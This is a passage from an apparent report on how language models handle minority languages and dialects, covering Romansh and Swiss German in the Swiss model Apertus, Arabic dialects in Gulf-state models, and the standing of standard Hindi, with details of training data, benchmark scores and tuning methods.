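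Romansh, a Romance language of the eastern canton of Graubünden, has about 60,000 speakers but five regional written forms: Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter and Vallader. In 1982 the Zurich linguist Heinrich Schmid designed a common standard, Rumantsch Grischun. He compared Sursilvan, Surmiran and Vallader and usually chose the form that most of them shared. This is one of the methods Haugen described for avoiding a choice between groups.

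The federal and cantonal governments adopted Rumantsch Grischun for official texts. In 2003 the canton also decided to print new Romansh schoolbooks only in this common standard, and from 2007 some schools taught children to write it. Many parents objected that nobody spoke it at home, and within a few years many of these schools went back to the regional forms. A developer who wants a model to write Romansh therefore has to choose among six written forms, and many Romansh speakers dislike the official one.

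### What the developers taught Apertus

EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*, lists Swiss German and Romansh among the languages in the training data. That is a modest promise, since the data covers more than 1,800 languages and is about 60 per cent English. Antoine Bosselut, who helps lead the project, expects related languages to make up for some of the shortage of text. He says in *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking AI model* (Herzog, 2025) that Apertus can learn Romansh from little text because it has also learned Italian.

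*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists 4,184,087 supervised fine-tuning examples, of which 46,170 (1.1 per cent) are in Romansh and 6,179 (0.15 per cent) are in Swiss German dialects. Romansh has more than seven times as many examples as Swiss German, although Swiss German has about 80 times as many speakers. There are good reasons for this, since Romansh is a national language with dictionaries in all its written forms, while Swiss German speakers can write to a chatbot in Standard German, as they would to an office.

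The Romansh examples cover all six written forms but few kinds of text. They consist of dictionary entries to translate in both directions, sentences paired with German, French, Italian or English, and exercises in naming the regional form. These teach a model to translate Romansh and tell its forms apart, but do much less to teach it to hold a conversation in Romansh.

### How well does it handle them?

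Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested translation between German and each form of Romansh. They gave the models three example translations and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. A perfect match scores 100. The table shows translation from Romansh into German, which mainly tests understanding of Romansh.

| Written form | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B |
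|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| Vallader | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Sursilvan | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Surmiran | 26.7 | 34.3 |
| Puter | 27.2 | 33.7 |
| Sutsilvan | 20.3 | 27.9 |

The larger Apertus did better than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 35.6 on Rumantsch Grischun, 28.0 on Sursilvan and 16.0 on Sutsilvan. Both models scored highest on Rumantsch Grischun, the common standard, probably because governments publish in it, even though it is the only form that no region traditionally speaks. Scores were lowest on Sutsilvan, which has the fewest speakers.

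Apertus 70B was much worse at writing the regional forms. When translating from German, it had BLEU scores of 15.2 in Sursilvan, 12.2 in Vallader, 9.9 in Puter and 8.2 in Sutsilvan. BLEU scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable, and a translation into the wrong form of Romansh loses points even if every Romansh reader would understand it. Using the wrong form is still a fault here, and the developers later acknowledged that this first version struggled to keep the forms apart.

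In *Apertus tested*, the German professor Christian Winkler (not the Winkler who tested models on Bavarian) reports a small test of the 70B model. He asked it *Co haveis vus num?* ("What is your name?"), and it replied in English that it did not understand. It did translate a paragraph about a publishing house into Romansh well. His question was in Sursilvan, as *haveis* shows, while the translation uses the Rumantsch Grischun form *è* for "is", which Sursilvan spells *ei*. One question and one translation prove little, but they fit the fine-tuning data, which is mostly translation, and the higher scores for Rumantsch Grischun, the common standard. If the pattern is general, the default voice of Apertus in Romansh is this standard, which many schools rejected.

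Swiss German is harder to judge because the translation test covers only Romansh, and SwitzerlandQA, the developers' test of knowledge about the country, comes only in English, German, French, Italian and Romansh. Winkler tried Friulian and Ladin, two relatives of Romansh spoken in Italy, but not Swiss German. The experiments with Bavarian and other German dialects give reason to expect problems with Swiss German too.

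*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that critics called Apertus "unusable" within weeks of its launch, but they meant the model as a whole. The journalist François Pilet, whom Herzog quotes, mocked it for describing Chillon Castle as a fortified village in the middle of the lake. Those complaints are about factual errors, so they are not evidence that the model failed in Swiss German in particular.

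Apertus is weak on facts, including facts about Switzerland. On SwitzerlandQA, Apertus 70B answered 67.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 74.3 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Apertus had better results than most other models whose training data is public, but developers who respect website owners' objections and avoid restrictive licences have less text to train on.

### From the Charter to the weights

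After supervised fine-tuning, Hernández-Cano and colleagues tuned Apertus on preferences, using the Charter for only some of the prompts. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, classed technical, factual and mathematical prompts as standard, because they have the same right answer whatever a person's politics. It classed prompts whose answers depend on ideological commitments as controversial. After adding more prompts about toxic or disputed subjects, the researchers had 380,537 standard prompts and 72,698 controversial ones.

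The sorting is rough. It matched 73 per cent of 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities, and the volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52 per cent of the items. A request to write a letter in Swiss German would probably count as standard, in which case the Charter would have no influence on how the model learned to answer it.

The researchers next collected 21 sample answers to each standard prompt: two from each of five Llama and Qwen models, an extra one from a Qwen model playing a character based on the Charter, and ten from Apertus itself. Foreign models therefore wrote 11 of the 21, but the selection process gave them more influence than that share suggests. The researchers kept two answers per prompt. The better one had to score higher than all ten from Apertus, so it always came from Llama or Qwen. The worse one had to score below the 20th percentile of Apertus's answers.

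The scores for standard prompts came from a general reward model built on Llama, which its makers had trained on 26 million preference pairs. For controversial prompts, Qwen3-32B received the full text of the Charter, the question and one answer, with an instruction to reply only with a number from 1 to 9. The researchers did not simply take the number it chose. They used the probability that Qwen gave to each possible number:

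score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 9 × P(9)

If Qwen assigns equal probability to 7 and 8, for example, the answer scores 7.5. Qwen then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to rank them.

To check this judge, the researchers had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse in several rounds and tested whether the judge ranked the versions correctly. This shows that Qwen can recognise flaws it introduced itself, but not that Swiss people would apply the Charter the same way.

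Training on the scores used *quantile reward policy optimization* (QRPO). Unlike DPO, which the Portuguese team used, QRPO gives each answer a rank of its own. The rank *R* is the share of Apertus's ten sample answers that scored no higher, so an answer that matches or beats eight of them has a rank of 0.8. Training then reduces

loss = (*R* − β log *Z* − β log [P(answer now) ÷ P(answer before tuning)])²

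Here β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and *Z* is a constant that depends on β and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average β was about 0.03 after adjustment for answer length. With that value, the loss reaches zero when an answer of rank 1 is about 33 times as probable as before and an answer of rank 0.9 about 1.2 times as probable. Answers of rank 0.8 or lower should become less probable. A short training run only moves the model towards these targets, but the targets show how strongly the method favours the very best answers. Like other preference tuning, the method can't teach the model to reply in Swiss German unless some of the sample answers are in dialect.

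Using a foreign judge is partly defensible because Qwen applied a text that people in Switzerland had written, and much of that text, such as the instruction to refuse harmful requests, takes little local knowledge to apply. Since the developers published their method and data, a critic could repeat the scoring with another judge. The objection to a foreign judge is stronger for words like "fair" and "respectful", which readers interpret differently on disputed subjects. A judge from a Chinese company might apply them differently to Taiwan than a reader in Geneva would.

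### What 163 people agreed to

The Charter is just over two pages long. Its stated sources include Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. Its 11 articles cover the quality of answers, knowledge and reasoning, respectful communication, preventing harm, conflicts between values, the limits of professional advice, collective decisions, personal autonomy, long-term thinking, human control, and honesty about being an AI. The article on human control requires that "ultimate control and decision-making authority always remain with humans". No article is devoted to which language or dialect the model should use.

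To find out whether the public agreed, Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through the online platform Prolific and a laboratory at ETH. About 88 per cent passed a basic attention check. Participants read the articles one at a time and said to what extent AI chatbots should follow each, from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not".

The researchers report average agreement of 97.3 per cent and conclude that the Charter captures shared Swiss values. That figure excludes "neutral" and "unsure" answers. With them included, about 91 per cent of answers were positive, which is still very high. The published numbers also contain errors. The agreement rates for the 11 articles average 96.4 per cent, not 97.3. Several table entries are 0.5 per cent, but one person out of 143 is 0.7 per cent, so an entry that small would require at least 182 respondents.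 These errors don't change the overall picture, but they make it unclear how many people the table covers.

The sample is large enough to show that most people like these principles, at least among those who join online panels and university studies, but it is far too small to compare language regions. About 62 per cent of Swiss residents have German as a main language, 23 per cent French, 8 per cent Italian and 0.5 per cent Romansh. A sample of 143 that matched the population would include about 33 French speakers, 11 Italian speakers and at most one Romansh speaker. Even if 24 per cent of the country's Italian speakers rejected an article, there would be about a one in 20 chance that all 11 in the sample accepted it. The published table gives totals by article but not by region, so it is not known how many participants came from Ticino or French-speaking Switzerland.

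The other problem is that hardly anyone would object to such principles, and more participants would not solve it. Preventing harm won 98.9 per cent agreement, and would probably win similar agreement in any country. Participants could approve every article because approving one did not require giving up anything else.

When the researchers asked people to rank the articles by importance, sound knowledge and reasoning came first by a wide margin. Collective decisions, long-term thinking and the handling of value conflicts ranked among the least important. The article on collective decisions is the one that most resembles Swiss political tradition, so the qualities participants valued most in a chatbot were not especially Swiss.

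Swiss people disagree about how to apply such principles, sometimes along language lines. When voters narrowly rejected joining the European Economic Area in 1992, the French-speaking cantons voted in favour, while most German-speaking cantons and Italian-speaking Ticino voted against. Voters on both sides could have accepted an article about considering long-term effects and still wanted different answers to a question about Europe.

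Hernández-Cano and colleagues justify a separate process for controversial subjects by citing research showing that preferences differ greatly between countries and cultures. They did not examine whether preferences also differ within Switzerland. A better survey would show people in each language region two answers to a disputed question and ask which one follows the Charter. It could also test whether Qwen's scores match people's choices, and whether they match more closely in some regions than in others.

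### Apertus 1.5

The three institutions released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). It accepts images and sound as well as text, and can reason at length before it answers. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's text fine-tuning data, which the table compares with that of the first version.

| Fine-tuning examples | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Romansh, six written forms | 46,170 | 46,078 |
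| Additional German–Romansh translations | none | 30,000 |
| Swiss German dialects | 6,179 | 2,674 |
| Based on the Charter | 226 | 88 |
| All text examples | 4,184,087 | 3,707,851 |

Romansh gained examples, while Swiss German lost more than half of its own. The team removed duplicate prompts, which may account for some of the loss. Swiss German now makes up 0.07 per cent of the text examples.

The new Romansh examples address the mixing of written forms. Xu and colleagues took existing Romansh texts, used a classifier to identify the form of each, and had a machine translate them into German. They then trained Apertus to turn the German back into the original Romansh. With this method, called *back-translation*, any machine errors are in the German input, and the model learns to write the original text. Each of the six forms got 5,000 examples, although Sursilvan has many times more speakers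 than Sutsilvan. The team thus avoided making one form the norm, a choice that a schoolbook publisher with a limited budget could not easily avoid.

The web text for further pretraining went through a new quality filter. For the 100 languages with the most text, it kept the 10 per cent of documents that a classifier rated highest, and for the rest it kept a 10 per cent sample. Romansh and Swiss German are probably among the rest. If so, the classifier could not penalise their unusual spelling, but the filter still removed 90 per cent of their already scarce text.

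Speech could matter more to Swiss German speakers than any of this, as it could in South Tyrol. Apertus 1.5 takes in sound and produces only text, which suits recognising spoken dialect and answering in written German. Xu and colleagues report that its speech recognition is strongest on long recordings and on languages with less data. But none of the six speech collections used for fine-tuning is devoted to Swiss German. The largest consists of about 640,000 written conversations in which a speech synthesiser reads out the user's part, and the team dropped languages that the synthesiser did not support. Liip, a Zurich digital agency that works with Apertus, calls the audio input experimental.

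The model has been most useful for translation between the larger languages. Ticino has decided to use it to translate administrative documents, and Ibrahim reports that the canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and does not want to send them to a foreign company. A public model can therefore help a linguistic minority without writing any dialect. On Swiss government texts, the 8B version translates between German, French and Italian almost as well as Google's much larger Gemma 4 31B, according to an automatic measure. Gemma still answers more questions about Switzerland correctly, scoring 77.8 per cent on SwitzerlandQA compared with 69.8 per cent for Apertus 1.5 70B.

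The team also changed how it uses the Charter. It first tuned the models with DPO on general prompts. For the 8B model, a newer Qwen model chose the better answers for their helpfulness, without reference to the Charter. A short final stage then used the Charter. Apertus answered a question, and Qwen used the answer and the Charter to write advice on improving the answer. Apertus then assigned new probabilities to the words of its original answer with this advice in view, and training taught it to give similar probabilities without the advice. This stage took two hours and used 8,354 safety prompts, which were more about harm than about the political and cultural disputes for which the Charter was written.

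Xu and colleagues also tried letting Apertus criticise its own answers. This worked better for the Charter, with a win rate of 73.2 per cent compared with 67.4 per cent for Qwen's advice. But it lowered the model's mathematics results by about 3 per cent, so they chose Qwen.

The results of this second round support the suspicion that the Charter is very general. On a test of how well answers follow it, the 8B model rose from 34.3 to 56.8 during the general preference tuning and then to 66.7 in the Charter stage, so more than two-thirds of the improvement came from training for helpfulness. The 70B model skipped the Charter stage because early trials had made it worse at mathematics (the team later traced this to a faulty tokenizer setting), and it still reached 72.2. A model can apparently follow most of the Charter with little training on it. The test may partly reward thorough and polite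 answers of any kind, which would make it a poor measure of Swiss values.

In 2025 the developers said they planned to open the Charter to revision by other institutions and communities. Apertus 1.5 uses the version published with the first model.

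## The Gulf states: Arabic models between the written standard and spoken dialects

Arabic has a written standard and spoken dialects, as German does in Switzerland, but more than 20 countries share the Arabic standard and nobody grows up speaking it. Modern Standard Arabic descends from the classical language of the Quran, and people use it in newspapers, schoolbooks, official documents and news broadcasts. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) notes that children learn it at school after a dialect, and that people with little schooling often know it poorly. A model that writes the standard by default therefore favours educated people more than people from a particular region.

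State-backed institutions in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have all built Arabic models. They have little text to work with, because Arabic makes up only about 0.5 per cent of the web, according to *Fanar 2.0*, the technical report on Qatar's newest model (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026).

### The standard and the dialects

Linguists usually group the dialects by region: Maghrebi from Morocco to Libya, Egyptian and Sudanese along the Nile, Levantine in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, and Gulf Arabic in the east. Many treat Iraqi and Yemeni dialects as further groups. Neighbouring dialects overlap a great deal, but distant ones can be hard to follow. Robinson and colleagues cite an estimate that Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian. They also give this example, in which the three versions have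 no word in common:

| Variety | "I want to tell you something very good" | In Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | أريد أن أخبرك بشيء جيد جداً | *urid an ukhbirak bi-shay jayyid jiddan* |
| Egyptian | عايز اقلك حاجة كويسة أوي | *ayiz a'ullak haga kwayyisa awi* |
| Jordanian | بدي قولك اشي كتير منيح | *biddi 'ullak ishi ktir mnih* |

People also write dialect in Latin letters and digits, especially in messages. In this system, called Arabizi, Egyptian *haga* ("thing") becomes *7aga*.

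In his 1959 essay on diglossia, Charles Ferguson found that Arabic speakers often regarded the standard as the only real Arabic, and might say that a fluent dialect speaker who had not learned the standard "doesn't know Arabic". They considered the standard more beautiful, more logical and better suited to important thoughts. Ferguson traced this ranking partly to religion, since Muslims believe that the Quran contains the words of God, and partly to a long and admired literature. It is easy to believe that dialect has no grammar because children pick it up at home without explicit rules, while schools teach the standard through them.

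In Milroy's account, a way of speaking gains prestige from the people who speak it. This fits Arabic less well, because standard Arabic has no native speakers. Its prestige comes from texts and from the people who have studied them.

### How much dialect do the models learn from?

The Emirati model Jais comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and two companies, Cerebras and Inception. *Jais 2* (2026), the paper on the second version, reports about 600 million tokens of dialect text, which the team collected under close human supervision. The dialect text covers 17 varieties but is mostly Moroccan, Egyptian, Gulf, Iraqi and Emirati. This collection was about 0.1 per cent of the 624-billion-token Arabic corpus, though the web text in the corpus probably contains more dialect.

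The third version, from November 2026, was trained on far more dialect text, but other models generated most of it. *Jais 3* (2026) explains that there is far too little natural Arabic text to fill the training budget. In the main stage of further pretraining, natural web text and literature supplied 19 per cent of the 201.5 billion tokens, and machine-generated dialect text supplied roughly 20 per cent, about four-fifths of it in Arabizi. For part of this text, the Chinese model GLM-5 translated English conversations into a dialect, Jais 2 wrote a second version, and a judge model scored both for dialect accuracy, meaning and naturalness.

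The Jais team also had the model Qwen rewrite web pages in formal, simplified and humorous styles. About 88 per cent of the humorous text was in dialect. This pattern follows an old convention, since Ferguson had listed political cartoon captions among the uses of dialect. But a model trained on such text may learn to associate dialect with humour.

The Jais team's filters would have discarded much of the dialect text. The default rules rejected every Arabizi document. A list of offensive words also matched parts of harmless ones, such as *zabun* ("customer"), and correcting it restored 76.4 per cent of the dialect documents it had removed. The blocklist for the English corpus C4 had a similar effect on African American English, but the Jais team noticed the problem because they read samples of the rejected text and knew which collections were in dialect. Developers can easily miss such a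 mistake in an ordinary web crawl, where dialect pages are mixed with everything else.

Qatar's Fanar 2.0 continues the pretraining of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Abbas and colleagues list dialect among the 410 billion tokens of Arabic they had collected, without giving its share. To filter the text, they used small language models trained on Arabic Wikipedia, and dropped pages that these models predicted badly as well as pages that were too simple. A second filter, a classifier for educational content, removed about 20 per cent of what was left. Arabic Wikipedia is written in Modern Standard Arabic, so the first filter could easily have removed dialect as noise. Measuring how much dialect was lost would require a sample of pages that speakers had labelled by dialect.

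The Saudi Data and AI Authority developed ALLaM. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024) describes adding Arabic tokens to a model's vocabulary and training it on Arabic and English together. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 400 experts and 160 government organisations helped compile the data. Government offices write in standard Arabic, so their texts would have strengthened the model's standard Arabic more than its dialects.

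Falcon-Arabic, an Emirati model with 7 billion parameters, relied on text originally written in Arabic instead of translations. *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025) reports that Falcon-Arabic's developers also added 32,000 Arabic tokens to the vocabulary, partly to handle dialects better. But Jais 3's developers later used translation to get enough dialect text.

### Who wrote and judged the answers?

The general instruction data for Jais 2 covers only two dialects, Egyptian (1.85 million examples) and Moroccan (458,000). Neither is the dialect of the country that built the model. The developers considered covering every dialect impractical and chose widely spoken ones with enough data. For other dialects they used translation exercises, which, like the Romansh exercises for Apertus, do little to teach a model to hold a conversation.

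*Jais 2* lists 13 dialects covered in fine-tuning, but some had very little data. The translation datasets include no training examples for Sudanese, Omani or Baharna (spoken in Bahrain), and the Saudi dialect Najdi appears only in test data. These dialects may appear in other training tasks, such as identifying a text's dialect. The paper also gives the code for Iraqi Arabic to the Yemeni dialect of Taiz and Aden, and the code for Libyan Arabic to Hadrami, another Yemeni dialect, so readers can't be sure which dialects the developers meant.

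The Jais 3 team used Google's Gemma 4 to generate 1.38 million questions and answers about the 22 countries of the Arab League. About 70 per cent are in the dialect of the country concerned, but those about Somalia, Djibouti and the Comoros are only in standard Arabic. The team then used Gemma and Qwen to check the facts. Qwen flagged answers in dialect more often, while the answers Gemma flagged more often contained real errors. The team rejected an answer only when both models flagged it, which probably kept many dialect answers that Qwen alone would have removed.

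Another set trains Jais 3 to answer what a person meant when their question is badly written. It groups dialect mixed into standard Arabic with typos and words run together. This training helps dialect speakers, but the grouping treats an ordinary way of writing Arabic as a fault.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded Jais 3 for five skills, two of them in standard grammar: explaining a word's role in a sentence and adding the vowel marks that Arabic writing usually omits. In an experiment with the 3.7-billion-parameter model, this training changed the score on dialect questions by less than one point. The training doesn't seem to have harmed the model's understanding of dialect, but the experiment did not measure which variety of Arabic the model answered in.

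Fanar's tuning data also came largely from models. Abbas and colleagues filtered public datasets with Qwen, translated what remained into Arabic and had several models write more. A panel of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Cohere models scored the new answers. The 280,000 preference pairs included answers that Fanar's users had disliked, each paired with a better one. So users in Qatar had some influence on Fanar, although the better answers came from the same models as the other answers.

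### AL-QASIDA: understanding a dialect and answering in it

Robinson and colleagues tested nine models in eight dialects: Kuwaiti, Saudi, Syrian, Palestinian, Sudanese, Egyptian, Algerian and Moroccan. In one test, they gave the model an instruction in dialect and expected a reply in the same dialect. They put everyday phrases, encyclopaedia sentences, tweets and song lyrics into instructions that native speakers had translated. In another test, they asked in English for a reply in a particular dialect.

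Two classifiers scored each reply. One estimated how far it was in dialect, from 0 for pure standard to 1 for pure dialect. The other estimated the probability that it came from the right country. The final score is

score = degree of dialect × probability of the right country

A reply with a dialect level of 0.9 and a 60 per cent probability of being Egyptian scores 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6). A reply in purely standard Arabic scores 0, regardless of the second classifier's output.

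Almost all average scores were below 0.5 when requests were in dialect. When requests were in English, only GPT-4o scored above 0.13, and only for half of the dialects. Most of the low-scoring replies were in standard Arabic, so confusion between dialects was a smaller problem. One of the researchers needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to answer in Egyptian Arabic.

The models understood dialect much better than they produced it. Two Egyptian speakers and one Syrian speaker judged answers from Command-R+ and GPT-4o, and found that the models usually followed the request in fluent Arabic, but in the wrong variety. Robinson and colleagues also report that models translated better from dialect into English than from English into dialect. This is weaker evidence because, as with Romansh, automatic scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable.

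When the models did use dialect, the speakers found it no less fluent than the models' standard Arabic. So the models could write dialect but seldom did. They were bad at translating between the standard and a dialect, often scoring no higher than if they had left the sentence unchanged.

Robinson and colleagues suspect that tuning causes the preference for the standard. The base versions of Cohere's Command models kept to the user's dialect better than the tuned versions, although they also tended to repeat the prompt and often failed to follow it. But tuned Llama 3.1 was among the best at staying in dialect, so tuning doesn't have to remove dialect. Whether it does may depend on the example answers used in tuning. Adding five example exchanges to the prompt also made Command-R+ use more dialect in every type of text.

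The study included two Arabic-focused models, AceGPT and SILMA, but none of the four Gulf families. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) has since reported the first test on Arabic models. It had to leave out the tweets, which include some of the most natural dialect writing, because X does not allow researchers to share them.

### Newer tests

Most newer benchmarks test understanding with multiple-choice questions. Abbas and colleagues compared several Arabic models on Belebele, a reading test in multiple dialects, and on AraDiCE, which has common-sense questions (PIQA) and exam questions (MMLU) in Egyptian and Levantine. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

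| Model | Belebele | PIQA, Egyptian | PIQA, Levantine | MMLU, Egyptian | MMLU, Levantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 77.2 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| Fanar 27B | 86.8 | 68.1 | 63.7 | 66.0 | 68.1 |
| Jais 2 70B | 86.7 | 66.2 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.5 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 64.3 | 65.6 |

Fanar leads Gemma, which shares its base model, by one to four points. Fanar's extra Arabic training seems to have helped a little, though the two models were also tuned differently. ALLaM scores lower partly because the version in the table is much smaller than the other models. The AraDiCE questions in these columns don't test Gulf Arabic.

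*DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) covers the Gulf with versions in Saudi and Emirati Arabic, alongside Egyptian, Syrian and Moroccan versions, and has 15,675 questions in all. The Jais team used three leading models to check the questions, and all three flagged a serious fault in 6 per cent, most often a wrong answer in the key. Small differences between models' scores on the uncorrected test may therefore mean little.

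*Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (2026) measured how much worse models did in each dialect than in the standard. On the Belebele test, the gap was 1.2 to 4.6 points wider for Jais 2 8B than for the model Jev, depending on the dialect, but these differences could all be due to chance. On another test, Jais 2's gap in Palestinian Arabic was clearly smaller than Jev's, by 4.1 points. *Jais 3* cites *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) as finding that models also do worse in dialect on open-ended tasks, including cultural reasoning, translation and writing in a requested dialect.

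The Saudi company HUMAIN offers a larger version of ALLaM, with 34 billion weights, through its service HUMAIN Chat. Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, gave it 23 prompts five times each, covering the written standard, five regional dialects and other subjects such as arithmetic and safety. Three models scored the answers, whereas Robinson and colleagues had used human judges because models are less accurate at rating dialect. Nacar judged ALLaM robust and culturally grounded, but each dialect's result depends on only a handful of prompts.

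*Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* tested whether a small amount of tuning could make the 7B model write Saudi dialects. The training data was 5,466 machine-written questions and answers, half in Najdi, which people speak around Riyadh, and half in Hijazi, from the region of Mecca and Jeddah. When a label naming the dialect preceded each request, the share of answers classified as Saudi rose from about 48 to 84 per cent, and the share in the written standard fell from about 33 to 6 per cent. This is a large effect for so little data, but the classifier detected only Gulf Arabic in general, so it could not show whether a Hijazi request got a Hijazi answer. Because each request named a dialect, the result also does not show which variety the model uses by default.

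### Is the standard neutral?

The case for using the standard variety as the default is stronger in Arabic than in most languages. Haugen warned that choosing one group's variety provokes the others, and standard Arabic avoids that choice because no country or tribe speaks it. In another 1959 essay, Ferguson noted that Arabic speakers tend to consider their own dialect the closest to the classical language, so they would be unlikely to agree on someone else's. Qatar and the Emirates also have many residents from Egypt, Syria and Sudan. A public chatbot that answered everyone in Gulf Arabic would favour citizens over these residents, who mostly learned the same standard at school.

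A short message may not show which dialect its writer speaks, which makes it hard to answer each person in their own dialect, even if that sounds fairer. The same sentence can be correct in Syria, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. Robinson and colleagues cite a study in which 66 per cent of a dialect classifier's supposed errors turned out not to be errors. If a model guesses wrong, a Palestinian may well find an answer in Egyptian dialect stranger than one in the written standard.

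Even if the written standard favours no region, it can still favour some people over others. Robinson and colleagues argue that skill in the standard goes with schooling, and so with social advantage, and that a model biased towards it could widen existing inequalities. Wealth does not always bring skill in the standard, since many rich families in the Gulf send their children to English-language schools. But an older person who never finished school has the most to gain from a patient explanation of a form, and may be the least able to understand it in the standard.

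*Jais 2* assumes that most Arabic speakers understand standard Arabic but prefer to interact in their dialect. If so, many people could write in dialect and read the answer in standard Arabic, much as South Tyroleans might with German. This works for people who read the standard easily but find it tiring to write. People who can't read well would instead need a model that understands speech and answers aloud.

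Speech systems are also short of dialect data. Fanar's speech recognition builds on a model whose original training recordings included 4,001 hours of Arabic, according to *HARNESS* (2026). About 90 per cent of this was in standard Arabic or was labelled only "general Arabic". The developers added YouTube recordings from 15 Arabic-speaking countries to improve dialect coverage.

Standard Arabic is therefore a reasonable default for official letters and written answers to people whose dialect is unknown. The argument that it is neutral is much weaker for casual conversation, speech, and users who have asked for dialect, because in those cases using it doesn't avoid any dispute between regions and only makes the answer harder to follow or less natural.

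### Which dialects come second?

Developers who go beyond the standard still have to choose among the dialects, and they tend to choose the same few.

| Data or test | Dialects |
|---|---|
| Jais 2, general instructions | Egyptian, Moroccan |
| Jais 3, Arabizi corpus | Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine, Moroccan |
| AraDiCE questions used for Fanar 2.0 | Egyptian, Levantine |
| DialectalArabicMMLU | Egyptian, Syrian, Moroccan, Saudi, Emirati |
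| AL-QASIDA | Egyptian, Sudanese, Syrian, Palestinian, Kuwaiti, Saudi, Algerian, Moroccan |

Egyptian appears in every row. It has more than 100 million speakers, its own Wikipedia, and a film and television industry watched across the region. Moroccan does well partly because researchers had already built a dialect model, Atlas-Chat, and published its data. Gulf governments paid for the models, but their own dialects rank behind Egyptian wherever the choice of dialect depends on how much text already exists.

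One city's dialect often represents a whole country. For everyday phrases, AL-QASIDA used the speech of Cairo for Egypt, Riyadh for Saudi Arabia and Fes for Morocco. A model could do well on these phrases and still have trouble with the way people speak in Upper Egypt or Jeddah.

Ferguson predicted that over about two centuries Arabic would slowly develop several standard languages, each based on a dialect but with many words from the present standard. He thought the most likely were a Maghrebi standard, an Egyptian one based on Cairo's speech, and an eastern one. Language models could push usage in that direction if they answered everyone from a region in the same mixture of dialect and standard. In a sample conversation in *Jais 2*, the model translates "How are you?" into the standard and four regional forms: Levantine, Egyptian, Gulf and Maghrebi. It gives no version for Iraq, Sudan or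 Yemen.

When a dialect has few written texts, developers may use machine-written ones. For the Iraqi translation exercises in Jais 3, the team started from English sentences, had a model turn them into Iraqi Arabic and then translated the result back into English. Gemma wrote the answers and judged whether they were good Iraqi Arabic. If Gemma's Iraqi Arabic differs from how people speak in Baghdad, it could approve its own mistakes, and Jais 3 would learn them. Speakers of the dialect could catch such errors by checking a sample, which would take far less work than writing the whole collection by hand.

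## India: which languages count and what is filed under Hindi

Standard Hindi developed from the speech of one region, and many people there learn something close to it at home, whereas nobody grows up speaking standard Arabic. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and Indians speak many more. Teams that build models for India usually announce how many Indian languages the models cover, often ten or 22. Bhojpuri has more than 50 million speakers, but it is on neither the list of ten nor the list of 22 because officials count it as Hindi.

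### From Khari Boli to standard Hindi

Standard Hindi is based on Khari Boli, the speech of Delhi and the area around Meerut to its north-east. Until the nineteenth century, poets in northern India mostly preferred other varieties. Tulsidas wrote his sixteenth-century retelling of the Ramayana in Awadhi, and Surdas wrote in Braj. The most prestigious written form of Khari Boli was Urdu, which uses a Perso-Arabic script and takes much of its formal vocabulary from Persian and Arabic.

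From about 1800, writers at Fort William College, a British training college in Calcutta, produced Khari Boli prose in the Devanagari script with few Persian words. Later in the century, campaigners demanded that courts and schools use this form instead of Urdu, and writers added learned vocabulary from Sanskrit. Everyday Hindi and Urdu still share a grammar and are nearly one language, but their most formal registers are mutually unintelligible, according to *A Pāninian Foundation for Indic Language Processing* (2026). After independence, a government commission coined many more Sanskrit-based terms. An official letter may call a telephone *dūrbhāṣ* ("far speech"), while nearly everyone says *phone*.

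*Automatic Identification of Closely-related Indian Languages* (2018) quotes a description of standard Hindi as a "top-down state-imposed linguistic norm". The paper places Hindi at the western end of a continuum that runs east through Braj, Awadhi and Bhojpuri to Magahi.

Standard Hindi is very close to the speech of its home region. For *INDIC-DIALECT*, Sharma, Ravikiran and colleagues (2026) had native speakers translate 1,000 Hindi sentences into regional dialects. In their printed example, about how cosmic rays form, the version from Meerut, which is in that home region, is identical to the standard. The version in Kulluvi, spoken in the Himalayas, keeps the Sanskrit words for "teacher" and "cosmic" but changes most of the small grammatical words.

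### What the constitution does

Article 343 of the constitution makes Hindi, written in Devanagari, the official language of the central government. The constitution names no national language. It allowed English to continue in official use for 15 years, until 1965, and let Parliament extend that period, which it did.

Article 351 of the constitution requires the central government to spread and enrich Hindi. Its vocabulary should draw "primarily on Sanskrit and secondarily on other languages". The article also mentions Hindustani, the everyday speech that Hindi and Urdu share, as a source of forms and expressions. The constitution therefore directly supports the Sanskrit-based register.

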